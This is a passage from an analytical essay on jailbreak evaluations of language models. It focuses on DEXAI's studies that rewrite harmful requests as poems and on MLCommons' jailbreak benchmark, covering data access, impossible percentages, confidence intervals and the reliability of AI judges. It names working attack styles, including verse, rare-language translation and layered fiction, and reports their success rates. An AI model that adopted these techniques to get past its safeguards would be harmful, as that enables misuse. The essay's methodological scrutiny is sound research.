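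MLCommons' policy is much better than an offer of access at the authors' discretion, such as the one in DEXAI's stories paper, because it lists what the organisation has withheld and explains why. But its disclosure section gives no criteria for who counts as a trusted researcher, and the only inspection it reports is a member organisation's review of the attack implementations. MLCommons still chooses who may check its work, whereas in the protein study someone other than the researchers decides.

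| | DEXAI's stories paper | MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 | Protein study in *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | The lab | MLCommons | IBBIS, a separate non-profit |
| Who may apply or inspect | Researchers with a "legitimate scientific interest" | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers | People with a legitimate reason to use the material |
| What they may see | "Additional materials", unspecified | Attacks, prompts, answers, human labels and scoring records | The restricted data and software |

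Access can also depend on how risky each file is. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends basing access to each tool on how dangerous it is. An AI evaluator could likewise post counts and labels publicly, show ordinary fraud prompts to any identified researcher, and require strict vetting for answers about pathogens. DEXAI's January policy applies the same rule to every prompt and answer, including those about nerve agents and those about gaslighting.

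### Confidentiality and the Surgisphere case

Testing firms have clients, and some of their data may concern identifiable people. A duty of confidentiality applies if releasing a file would expose information that the firm has promised, or is legally required, to protect. Hospital records are the obvious example, and protecting them was the stated reason for secrecy in a scandal that began in May 2020.

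Surgisphere was a healthcare analytics company that claimed to hold patient data from hospitals around the world. Its founder, Sapan Desai, co-authored two prominent papers that used the data. According to The BMJ, the first appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May and found no greater risk of harm among covid-19 patients who took certain blood-pressure drugs. The second, published in *The Lancet* on 22 May, linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to dangerous heart rhythms and a higher risk of death in covid-19 patients.

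Other researchers soon questioned whether the data were real. With Desai's consent, his three co-authors on the *Lancet* paper arranged an independent review to find out where the data came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. *Thank you James Watson thank you Peter Ellis* (2020), a blog post that reprints the co-authors' statement, reports that Surgisphere refused to transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit to the reviewers' servers. The company said that doing so would violate client agreements and confidentiality requirements.

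Two weeks after publication, the three co-authors asked *The Lancet* to retract the paper. According to the notice, quoted in The Scientist's *Lancet Retracts Surgisphere's Study on Hydroxychloroquine*, they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". The other paper was also retracted, and *Open science saves lives* counts both among four covid-19 articles that journals had withdrawn over concerns about possible fabrication or falsification.

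Surgisphere's explanation could have been true. Hospitals restrict what companies may do with patient records, and a contract might well forbid copying them to another organisation's servers. But even a true explanation would not have made the results more credible, because nobody outside the company, including the co-authors, could confirm that the records existed.

A study can be checked even when its patient data are confidential. *COVID-19 therapeutics* describes two large trials of hydroxychloroquine. In each, a committee separate from the investigators reviewed the data while patients' records remained private. The committee for the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial found no reason in the mortality data to change the trial. The committee for Britain's RECOVERY trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths, and the investigators stopped enrolling patients to receive it.

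*The Lancet* later changed its rules for papers based on large real-world datasets. The Hospitalist reports that editors must now find at least one reviewer who knows the dataset in detail and, if the dataset is very large, must also consult a data science expert. A reviewer with that knowledge of the dataset might have asked early on which hospitals had supplied the records.

DEXAI can't cite client confidentiality for its three preprints, because the lab wrote or generated the prompts itself and sent them to well-known models through their standard interfaces. The reason could apply to a firm that reports on tests of its clients' chatbots, which may have to hide the clients' names, the details of their systems and any customer records that appear in the answers. The firm should still say how many systems it tested, how many prompts it sent and how many answers it labelled unsafe. If it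 reports that "40% of attacks on banks succeeded", readers need to know whether it tested two banks or 50. In a very small market, where even the number of clients might identify one of them, the firm could give a range. If a contract forbids sending files elsewhere, the firm could ask the client to let an auditor inspect them on site, or use one of the technical methods for checking files that stay private.

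### Trade secrets

A testing firm may have spent years building a collection of attacks, or software that generates them. If it published everything, a rival could sell the same service without doing the work. The firm has a legitimate commercial reason to keep this material private as long as it gives an advantage and rivals don't already have it.

The concern that competitors will copy a firm's testing tools is a reason to withhold the tools, but not the results of using them. A competitor can't reconstruct an attack from the fact that it succeeded on 310 of 500 attempts, or from a table showing that prompt 14 failed against one model and worked against another. The concern also doesn't explain why a firm would refuse to let a university or a public body inspect the tools under a confidentiality agreement, since neither sells the same service.

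DEXAI's public explanations for withholding material cite danger rather than trade secrets. A claim of trade secrecy would also be awkward because Bisconti and colleagues write that they chose three judge models anyone can download so that outsiders could replicate and audit the evaluation. But auditors who download the models still have nothing for them to judge, because the lab published neither the exact instructions nor the answers for that study.

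Readers may find it hard to tell commercial secrecy from caution, because a firm could withhold the same prompts for either reason. They can look at how the firm treats its harmless material. If it also refuses to release labels without text, or prompts on topics that pose little danger, then danger is not the whole reason. The firm may be protecting a product, or it may not have wanted to do the extra work.

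### Cost

Preparing data for release takes time because someone has to remove personal details, explain the columns, and check the answers for dangerous content. Spending one minute on each of the 60,000 answers in the larger poetry experiment would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Running a system of restricted access costs money, which is why Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment. A small firm could reasonably decide that it doesn't have the time or money for either.

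Publishing raw answers takes much less work when they are harmless. *RISE Humanities Data Benchmark* (Hindermann, Marti and colleagues, 2026), from a research unit at the University of Basel, tests models on tasks such as working with historical documents. It releases every stored run with the models' original responses, and an updated dataset with each version of the software. The project lists 17 contributors and 13 benchmarks. Because it doesn't have to screen its answers for bomb-making instructions, it shows only that a project of this size can afford to store and post thousands of them.

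A table without text does not need such screening. The firm must already have the labels in some form, because it used them to calculate its percentages. For the larger poetry experiment, a file with one row for each answer, giving the prompt number, the model, the three judges' votes and any exclusion, would be a few megabytes. For the handwritten poems, the file would have 500 rows, and someone at the lab could probably prepare it in an afternoon.

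## Checking published figures without the data

DEXAI hasn't published the 500 verdicts on its handwritten poems, but it has published dozens of percentages calculated from them and from its larger experiments. Readers can use a calculator to check whether each percentage is possible, whether the tables agree with one another, and whether the text matches the tables. They can also work out how much a rate might vary by chance.

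### Percentages that no whole number can produce

An answer is either unsafe or not, so the number of unsafe answers is a whole number. If researchers score nine answers, the attack success rate can be 33.3% (three unsafe) or 44.4% (four unsafe), but never 40%. If a paper reports 40% of nine answers, at least one of those numbers is wrong.

*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) describes a way to check whether a published average of whole numbers is possible given the sample size. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Brown and Heathers designed the test for psychology, where researchers often average whole-number ratings, but it also works for percentages, because a percentage is an average of zeros and ones multiplied by 100. To test a rate of p% from N answers, a reader takes the whole number k nearest to p × N / 100 and calculates 100 × k / N. If the result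 doesn't round to p, no whole number of unsafe answers out of N could have produced the published rate.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 reported results in a form they could test. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained more than one.

In machine learning, *mlscorecheck* (2023) introduces software that tests whether several performance scores could all have come from the same experiment. Its developers had earlier used similar methods on research on detecting blood vessels in retinal images, and found systematic flaws affecting more than 100 papers.

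The test is useful only when N is small compared with the number of values a paper could print. A percentage with two decimal places can take about 10,000 values. With 1,200 answers, only 1,201 of them are possible, so the test would rule out a percentage picked at random about 88% of the time. With 30,000 answers, every two-decimal percentage is possible, so the test can't check DEXAI's headline rate of 43.07%, which comes from about 30,000 answers to verse.

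### The tables for the 20 handwritten poems

In the November 2025 poetry study, each of 25 models received each of 20 handwritten poems once. One table gives each model's unsafe rate across the 20 poems, so its figures should be multiples of 5%. Another gives each poem's unsafe rate across the 25 models, so its figures should be multiples of 4%. Every figure in both tables meets this requirement.

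The totals agree as well. The rates by model add up to 1,550%, which at 5% per answer makes 310 unsafe answers. The rates by poem add up to 1,240%, which at 4% per answer also makes 310. That is 62% of the 500 answers, as the abstract reports. It is also possible to fill in a grid of 25 models and 20 poems so that every row and column has its published total.

Because the totals agree, it's unlikely that anyone mistyped a figure in either table. But they would agree equally well if the judges had labelled many harmless answers unsafe, so the agreement doesn't make the labels more credible.

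### A rate that 1,200 answers cannot produce

For its larger experiment, the lab reports each model's unsafe rate on 1,200 plain prompts and on the same prompts rewritten as verse. It reports a rate of 0.82% for GPT-5 Nano on the plain prompts. Nine unsafe answers out of 1,200 would be 0.75%, and ten would be 0.83%, so 0.82% is impossible if the lab scored all 1,200.

Only three of the 25 models' rates on plain prompts are possible with 1,200 answers, and GPT-5 Nano's is not one of them. Random numbers would produce about as many possible rates. The lab reports discarding fewer than 1% of the rewritten prompts, but that wouldn't explain missing answers to the plain ones.

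The most likely explanation is innocent: some requests failed or some answers never received a usable label, and the lab left them out of the denominator without saying so. A rate of 0.82% fits nine unsafe answers out of 1,091 to 1,104. Ten unsafe answers would require a total of at least 1,213, but there were only 1,200 prompts. If so, at least 96 of GPT-5 Nano's 1,200 answers (8%) are missing from the calculation. The same applies to GPT-OSS-120B, which has the same rate.

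Another table supports this explanation. It lists an unsafe rate of 52.20% on verse for Moonshot AI, which developed two of the models, but the simple average of the two models' rates is 51.88%. Pooling all the answers would give 52.20% if Kimi K2 Thinking, which has the lower rate, had about 5% fewer scored answers than Kimi K2. The odd figures could also have another cause, such as averaging the rates for different types of harm instead of pooling the answers.

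The missing answers matter very little for the main result. If 5% of the answers to both verse and plain prompts were missing, the least favourable case would be that every missing answer to verse was safe and every missing answer to a plain prompt was unsafe. The rate of unsafe answers would then fall from 43.07% to 40.9% for verse and rise from 8.08% to 12.7% for plain prompts. The gap would still be 28 percentage points.

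Missing answers matter much more for the safest models. GPT-5 Nano's rate of unsafe answers rises from 0.82% on plain prompts to 1.47% on verse. If all its missing answers to plain prompts were unsafe, the plain-prompt rate would be 9% or 10%, and verse would seem to make the model safer. That is far-fetched, but a one-line count of the excluded answers would rule it out.

### Working out a missing denominator

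In their April 2026 benchmark paper, Galisai and colleagues report an overall unsafe rate for their rewritten prompts of 55.75% in the abstract and a summary table, but 55.14% in the results section. As a result, they give the gap between original and rewritten prompts as 51.9 points in one place and 51.3 in another.

The paper gives two overall rates, 55.75% and 55.14%. The first is the plain average of the rates listed in an appendix for all 31 models, so it gives every model equal weight. The second is probably the rate across all answers pooled, which gives less weight to models with missing answers. Either is a reasonable summary, but the paper doesn't explain that it uses both.

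Readers can also use the GRIM test in reverse to recover a denominator that a paper leaves out. The same appendix gives each model's rate on prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For 18 of the 31 models, that rate matches a whole number out of 45, such as 24.4% (11 out of 45). Chance would produce only one or two such matches, so most models' CBRN rates appear to come from just 45 answers each.

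Another appendix gives the rate of unsafe answers for each of 15 types of harm, which is enough to reconstruct nearly all of a single model's results. For GPT-5.4, one set of whole-number counts that fits all 15 rates adds up to 208 unsafe answers out of 689, or 30.2%, which matches the model's published overall rate. The same counts also reproduce its published rates for all three risk categories.

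If this reconstruction is right, each model answered about 690 rewritten prompts, roughly a tenth of the 7,047 items the paper reports. The lab may have tested every model on a sample, or "items" may mean something other than prompts. Readers who assumed that each model answered all 7,047 would think its rate was much more precise than it is.

The list of models doesn't match the results either. It includes GPT-5.4 Nano, which has no row in the results, and omits MiniMax M2.7, which has one. The list seems more likely to be left over from an earlier draft than a sign that the lab dropped a model for doing too well. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest rate on the handwritten poems, so GPT-5.4 Nano might have had a low rate too, but even if it had refused everything, adding it would only have lowered the average from 55.75% to about 54%.

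### Where the text and the tables disagree

The text of the poetry paper also departs from its own tables in several places.

| Statement in the text | Figures in the tables |
|---|---|
| Claude models had unsafe rates of 45–55% on the handwritten poems | 45%, 35% and 10% |
| 13 models exceeded 70% | 12 did, and three more had exactly 70% |
| 5 models stayed below 35% | 4 did, and two more had exactly 35% |
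| 8 of the handwritten poems concerned CBRN weapons | 7 |
| DeepSeek models exceeded 95% | 95%, 95% and 85% |
| MLCommons' own jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate from about 10% to 20% | From 20.11% to 39.93% |
| Smaller models consistently refuse more often than larger ones from the same provider | GPT-OSS-20B had 65% and the larger GPT-OSS-120B had 50% |

Most of these are minor, and none changes the 62%. Not all of them make the models look worse, since the text also gives one too many models a rate below 35%.

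The last row is more serious because the paper builds an argument on it. The lab describes a "scale paradox" in which smaller models resist verse better, and offers three possible explanations. The GPT-5 models fit this pattern, but the two GPT-OSS models, also from OpenAI, do not. In the larger experiment, the smaller GPT-OSS model again did worse, giving unsafe answers to 23.26% of the verse prompts, compared with 8.94% for the larger one. A reader can therefore reject the word "consistently" using only the paper's tables.

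Slips like these are common in honest work. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and figures that don't match the text. The model flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. People examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83%. One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. All 2,500 papers had passed peer review, so a few wrong counts in a preprint are weak evidence of carelessness and no evidence of dishonesty.

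A paper's method section can reveal that its figures aren't comparable, even when the data are unpublished. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack had 392 attempts per request and succeeded if the most promising answer was harmful, while the established attack had one attempt. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison couldn't show that the new attack was better.

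DEXAI's poetry study avoids this problem because each model got one attempt at each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that when the problem does arise, it is often impossible to correct afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records.

### How much 20 prompts can establish

Even a correctly calculated rate is only an estimate of how a model would do on other prompts. A confidence interval expresses some of the uncertainty in that estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times with new prompts from the same source and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate.

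The formula in most textbooks takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. It fails badly for small tests. For a model with no unsafe answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 20 refusals proved that the model would always refuse. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests whose true rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p̂ from n prompts is:

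[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

These are the Wilson intervals for some of the models that DEXAI tested on its handwritten poems.

| Model | Unsafe answers out of 20 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
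| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

The study can distinguish Gemini 2.5 Pro from GPT-5, but not GPT-5 from GPT-5 Nano, whose results differ on only two poems. If those two models were equally likely to fail on any given poem, both differences would still favor the same model half the time. GPT-5 Nano's true failure rate could be as high as one in six, even though it scored 0%.

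The CBRN rates in the benchmark paper are also uncertain if each comes from only 45 answers. With that many answers, GPT-5.4's rate of 24.4% has a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 39%. Galisai and colleagues report that CBRN has the highest unsafe rate overall, but it is less than three points above the lowest category. That gap could easily be due to chance, especially if every model received the same 45 prompts.

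### Why 500 answers are not 500 independent tests

The overall 62% is less precise than a rate from 500 independent answers, which would have an interval of 58% to 66%. Its advantage in precision over the rate for any one model is therefore smaller than it may seem. Each poem accounts for 25 of the 500 answers, and a poem that works on one model is more likely to work on others, since it may be better disguised than the rest or ask for something that developers guard less carefully. Statisticians call such related answers a cluster.

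In the extreme case, each poem would work on every model or on none, and the 500 answers would contain no more information about poems in general than 20 answers would. The real data lie between that extreme and the case where all 20 poems are equally effective. If the poems were equally effective, chance would give their success rates a standard deviation of at most about 10 percentage points, but the published rates have a standard deviation of 17 points.

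A simple correction is to treat each poem's success rate as one observation. The standard deviation of those rates is 16.8 points, and dividing it by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of 3.8 points. The 95% interval is then 54% to 70%, about twice as wide as the first. For estimating how well such poems work on these 25 models, the 500 answers give about as much information as 170 independent ones.

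The correction can be larger in other studies. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluation results, cites work by Miller showing that accounting for clusters can more than triple standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction still leaves intervals too narrow when the dataset is small, so the interval here may need to be even wider than 54% to 70%.

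Clustering matters much less in the larger experiment, which has 1,200 prompts. Even if we counted each pair of plain and rewritten prompts as a single observation, the margin of error on the 35-point gap would be at most about five points.

None of these intervals allows for the lab's choice of models, which also affects the averages.

### How choosing prompts inflates a rate

Confidence intervals can also mislead if researchers picked the prompts because they worked, as DEXAI may have done with its "Top 20" poems. Selecting prompts this way can raise the reported rate.

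Some poems really are more successful than others, so reporting only the best ones gives a rate that is accurate for those poems but too high for poems in general. If DEXAI had reported only the seven most successful of its 20 poems, the rate would have been 78%.

Luck can also raise a published success rate. Suppose a team writes 60 poems, each with a 50% chance of working on any model, and tries them on five models. Some poems will succeed four or five times by chance. If the team keeps the best 20, those will have succeeded about 73% of the time. On new models they would succeed 50% of the time, because they are no better than the 40 the team discarded.

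According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), using the same data both to choose a prompt and to report how well it performs creates a bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The guide recommends choosing the prompt on one set of data and reporting results on another.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in systems that improve their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the system picked the one that scored best on a small set of questions. The researchers then compared that score with the instruction's accuracy on questions not used to choose it. Across nine settings, the winning version's advantage shrank by about as much as a statistical model of chance predicted.

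DEXAI could remove the inflation due to luck by using some models to choose the poems and reporting the poems' success on others, or by discarding the trial answers and collecting new ones. Neither step would make the chosen poems typical of poems.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack success rate as an estimate that depends on a defined population of harmful requests. If a team deliberately chose its strongest prompts to test the worst case, 62% would be a fair estimate of that, but a poor estimate of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed by writing a request as a poem.

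### What the printed figures cannot reveal

Passing these checks is weak evidence that a result is true. If someone invented 500 verdicts and calculated the percentages with a spreadsheet, the results would pass the GRIM test and both tables would add up to 310, though some fabricated medical data have been made less carefully. Biased data pass just as easily. If DEXAI's judges had wrongly labelled 100 harmless answers unsafe, the correct rate would be 42%, but the published rates would still be multiples of 4% or 5%.

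A failed check doesn't prove misconduct either. The 0.82% probably comes from missing answers, and the two overall rates in the benchmark paper probably come from two ways of averaging. A reviewer who finds such a figure still has good reason to ask for the denominator.

Omissions are the hardest problems to find from the page alone. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI models and two commercial reviewing tools to find them. The best system caught 71, for about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One was a paper's statement that it reported all its measures, manipulations and exclusions, and no system flagged that anything might be missing. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and newer models may do better.

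DEXAI's poetry paper has similar gaps. The odd percentages suggest that some answers are missing, but readers can't tell from the published figures whether the lab tried other poems and didn't report them.

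## Whether the automated judge measures harm

DEXAI's 62% figure for its handwritten poems depends on the accuracy of the judges' labels. If outsiders had the models' answers, they could read a few dozen and estimate how often the judges were wrong. The labels alone would at least show where the three judges disagreed. Without either, outsiders can't tell how much of the 62% comes from unsafe models and how much from the judges' mistakes.

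### Missed harm and false alarms

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a safe one. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. In practice, careful human labelling determines which answers count as safe or unsafe, and that labelling has errors of its own.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% labels 100 unsafe answers and 100 safe ones. It flags 95 of the unsafe answers and 20 of the safe ones, so it reports 115 unsafe answers when there are 100. In general:

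observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Anyone who knows both error rates can turn this around:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. DEXAI has not released either error rate for its judges, so the values below are assumptions, with sensitivity held at 95%.

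| DEXAI's published rate | Assumed specificity | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (handwritten poems) | 80% | 56% |
| 43.07% (benchmark prompts in verse) | 92% | 40% |
| 8.08% (the same prompts in plain prose) | 92% | 0.1% |

For the handwritten poems, the calculation is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.42 / 0.75. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in five would exaggerate the result by only six percentage points, because most of the answers are unsafe. For the plain prompts, the calculation is 0.0008 / 0.87. The judge in that row is much more accurate, yet the correction removes almost all of the 8.08%, because nearly all the answers are safe and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

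Low baselines are therefore the figures most sensitive to the judge's errors, and ratios built on them are even more sensitive. In the table, the correction widens the gap between verse and prose from 35 points to 40, but it raises the ratio from about five to more than 400, which is not credible. The lab's advertised "up to 18 times" has the same problem because it divides by Qwen3-Max's rate of 2.93% on plain prompts. That ratio would be 28 if the judge's specificity were 99%, and 57 if it were 98%.

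Human labels can't fully correct for the judge's errors. If DEXAI estimated the judge's specificity at 92% from 400 safe answers, sampling error in that estimate alone would make the corrected baseline uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on all the answers being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the same point about reusing one set of error rates for several models. DEXAI's result depends on whether the judges were as accurate on answers to verse as on answers to prose. If specificity was 98% on prose but only 60% on verse, the true rates would be 6.5% for prose and 5.6% for verse, and the effect of verse would disappear.

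The published tables give some evidence against such a collapse. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the correction is valid only if the observed rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate, so the observed rate is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. The judges flagged only 0.60% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to verse, so they can't have been flagging every answer that followed a poem. But most of Haiku's answers were probably plain refusals, which are easy to label. Answers that discuss the poem, stay vague or help a little are harder to label, and they would come mostly from other models.

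### The same attack at 96.0% and at 2.7%

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can change a result. The study tested eight known attacks on three small downloadable models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, that attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the scoring method.

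| Scoring method | What counts as success | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | The classifier's risk score exceeds 0.5 | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model with written criteria | The answer isn't a refusal and is specific and convincing enough | 4 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the model-based judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the final answers from Vicuna, one of the models, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

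The 2.7% isn't necessarily right either. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their model-based judge for this task, and the three methods also differed in how they chose among the answers to the four translations. The model-based judge also wasn't always the strictest. An attack that hides requests in layered fiction scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the model-based judge.

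DEXAI used language models as judges, so the failure of keyword matching doesn't directly apply to its results. But language models also disagree with one another. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models label the same 900 answers as refusing, evasive, compliant or gibberish. The share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The lowest figures came from small models, which tended to label harmful answers "evasive" when they were framed as fiction or history.

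One of DEXAI's judges, GPT-OSS-120B, did fairly well in that comparison. It labelled 22.7% of the answers compliant, while human annotators put the figure at 27.1%, though from a small sample. This is mildly reassuring about DEXAI's choice of judge, but it also shows that judges can underreport harm as well as overreport it.

### What people find when they check the judges

Maple and colleagues compared the judges in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark with human labels and found that the judges classified 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. Their sensitivity was about 84% and their specificity about 62%, close to the level at which DEXAI's verse effect would disappear in the example above. MLCommons had tuned its judges to miss as little harm as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms.

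Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every answer were safe, but MLCommons reports only 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. The answers that people labelled were probably harder than the typical answer in the benchmark. All 859 came from attacks, which were based on only 15 original requests. Readers therefore can't use the two error rates to correct the headline figures. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They rely more on comparisons between models, though they accept that the judges' errors may vary between models.

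*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion. People labeled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. Agreement among the judges was not a reliable sign that they were right, and averaging their scores didn't solve the problem. DEXAI's majority vote among three judges would offer little protection against mistakes that all three tend to make.

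By contrast, *GuidedBench* (2025) had two experts label 700 answers drawn at random from a jailbreak study. Three model-based judges agreed with the experts between 88.5% and 97.1% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. The two studies are compatible, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out every answer that the first judge had called safe, including the obvious refusals. Judges may do well on typical answers but poorly on disputed ones, in which case an attack that draws many borderline answers would get an unreliable score even from a judge that usually agrees with experts.

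Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly count an attack as successful on about 39.5% of requests if the attacker had 50 independent tries at each. DEXAI's single-attempt design avoids this problem too.

### Judges drawn from the tested models

The poetry study's three judges, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, were also among the models it tested, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the benchmark verse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, describes a conflict of interest when a model judges its own safety or that of a closely related model. MLCommons did not test the models it used as judges.

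The usual worry is self-preference, a judge model's tendency to rate its own output more favourably. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. That study measured general quality, and the evidence for self-preference in safety evaluations is weaker. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose judges were also among the models tested, compared the results from each judge separately and found no strong sign of self-preference.

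A model can give its own runs a lower unsafe rate than another judge does without favouring itself. In *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, GPT-5.5 had an unsafe rate of 64.9% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and 49.8% when GPT-5.5 judged its own saved runs. But Llama 3.2's rate fell by even more under the same change of judge, from 74.1% to 50.5%, so GPT-5.5 may just be a more lenient judge for most models.

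DEXAI's tables are similarly ambiguous. On the verse prompts, each judge had a lower unsafe rate than its closest relatives in the test. GPT-OSS-120B had a rate of 8.94%, against 23.26% for GPT-OSS-20B; Kimi K2 Thinking had 39.04%, against 64.72% for Kimi K2; and DeepSeek-R1 had 67.57%, against 71.94% and 76.71% for two other DeepSeek models. Self-preference would produce that pattern, but so would real differences in safety, and on the plain prompts DeepSeek-R1 did worse than both of its relatives. As *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a judge that favours its own answers may have given better ones, and separating the two explanations requires independent labels.

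Self-preference can't explain the 62%, because it would make the judges' own answers look safer. Even if it had lowered the unsafe rate of each of the three judges by 20 points, the average over 25 models would be only 2.4 points too low. Self-preference matters more for the ranking. DEXAI could settle most of the question by releasing the three votes on each answer, so that others could recount without the votes models cast on their own answers.

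### The claim that the figures are a lower bound

Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a likely lower bound because their evaluation was "deliberately conservative". But they also accept that model-based judges tend to overcount unsafe answers, so their argument holds only if the conservative design outweighed that bias.

An observed rate is too low only if missed harmful answers outnumber false alarms. Suppose the judges caught 95% of the harmful answers. For the 62% to be a lower bound, they could have wrongly flagged at most about 8% of the safe ones. The limit falls to about 4% for the 43.07% rate and 0.4% for the 8.08% rate. The lower-bound claim is therefore believable for the handwritten poems, but for the plain prompts it would require very few false alarms.

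The lab gives little evidence that its labelling was cautious. Bisconti and colleagues take their baseline rates, which are lower than those MLCommons reported, as a sign of stricter labelling. But the two studies tested different models, and safer models would also give a lower baseline. The lab did require two of three judges to agree before it counted an answer as unsafe. It also sent answers without a majority to human reviewers, but three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority. The reviewers would have seen an answer only if a judge returned no label or something else marked the case as uncertain, and the paper doesn't report how many answers they reviewed.

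Other papers report how many harms their automated judge missed and how many false alarms it raised, which shows whether the judge understates or overstates the rate of harm. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a check of 270 answers found 26 missed harms and 10 false alarms, which supports the paper's claim that its rates are lower bounds. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, found 3 missed harms and 43 false alarms in 500 answers and concluded that its rates were upper bounds. DEXAI has human labels for 600 answers and could report the same two counts.

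### Agreeing to help and giving usable help

A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still not measure harm, if it was instructed to measure something else. In the poetry study, an answer counted as unsafe if it merely went along with a harmful request. One of the paper's examples of an unsafe answer agrees cheerfully, promises a detailed procedure and breaks off before giving any. A real answer that began this way might continue with a workable method, material from an encyclopaedia or confident nonsense, and all three would count as unsafe under the lab's criteria.

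MLCommons scores the two things separately, each from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" is the extent to which an answer treats harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" is the extent to which it makes the behaviour easier to carry out. An answer can condemn poisoning and still explain how to do it. For most types of harm, a score of 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation, so MLCommons' headline rate also mixes tone with help, although its records list the two scores separately.

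The right measure depends on the type of harm. A hateful speech or a threatening letter does its damage as text, so a model that writes one has already given usable help, while instructions for making a weapon are dangerous mainly if the method works. Bisconti and colleagues average the results for both kinds of request, including poems about gaslighting and poems about enriching uranium.

Even judges designed to assess substance rarely check whether an answer is correct. The criteria that Nguyen and colleagues used measure how specific and convincing an answer is, and a fluent but made-up answer can be both. The human annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also labelled willingness to comply, not whether the instructions would work, so their 22% may still overstate the share of answers that could help someone.

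Splitting the score makes labelling harder. When nine people labelled the same 40 answers for MLCommons, they agreed more on whether an answer was a violation (reliability of 0.88) than on legitimization (0.54) or enablement (0.63).

### Which validation figures a paper must print

The most useful is a confusion matrix, a table that sets the human labels against the judge's. *SARSteer* includes this one:

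| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 271 | 43 |
| Human: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

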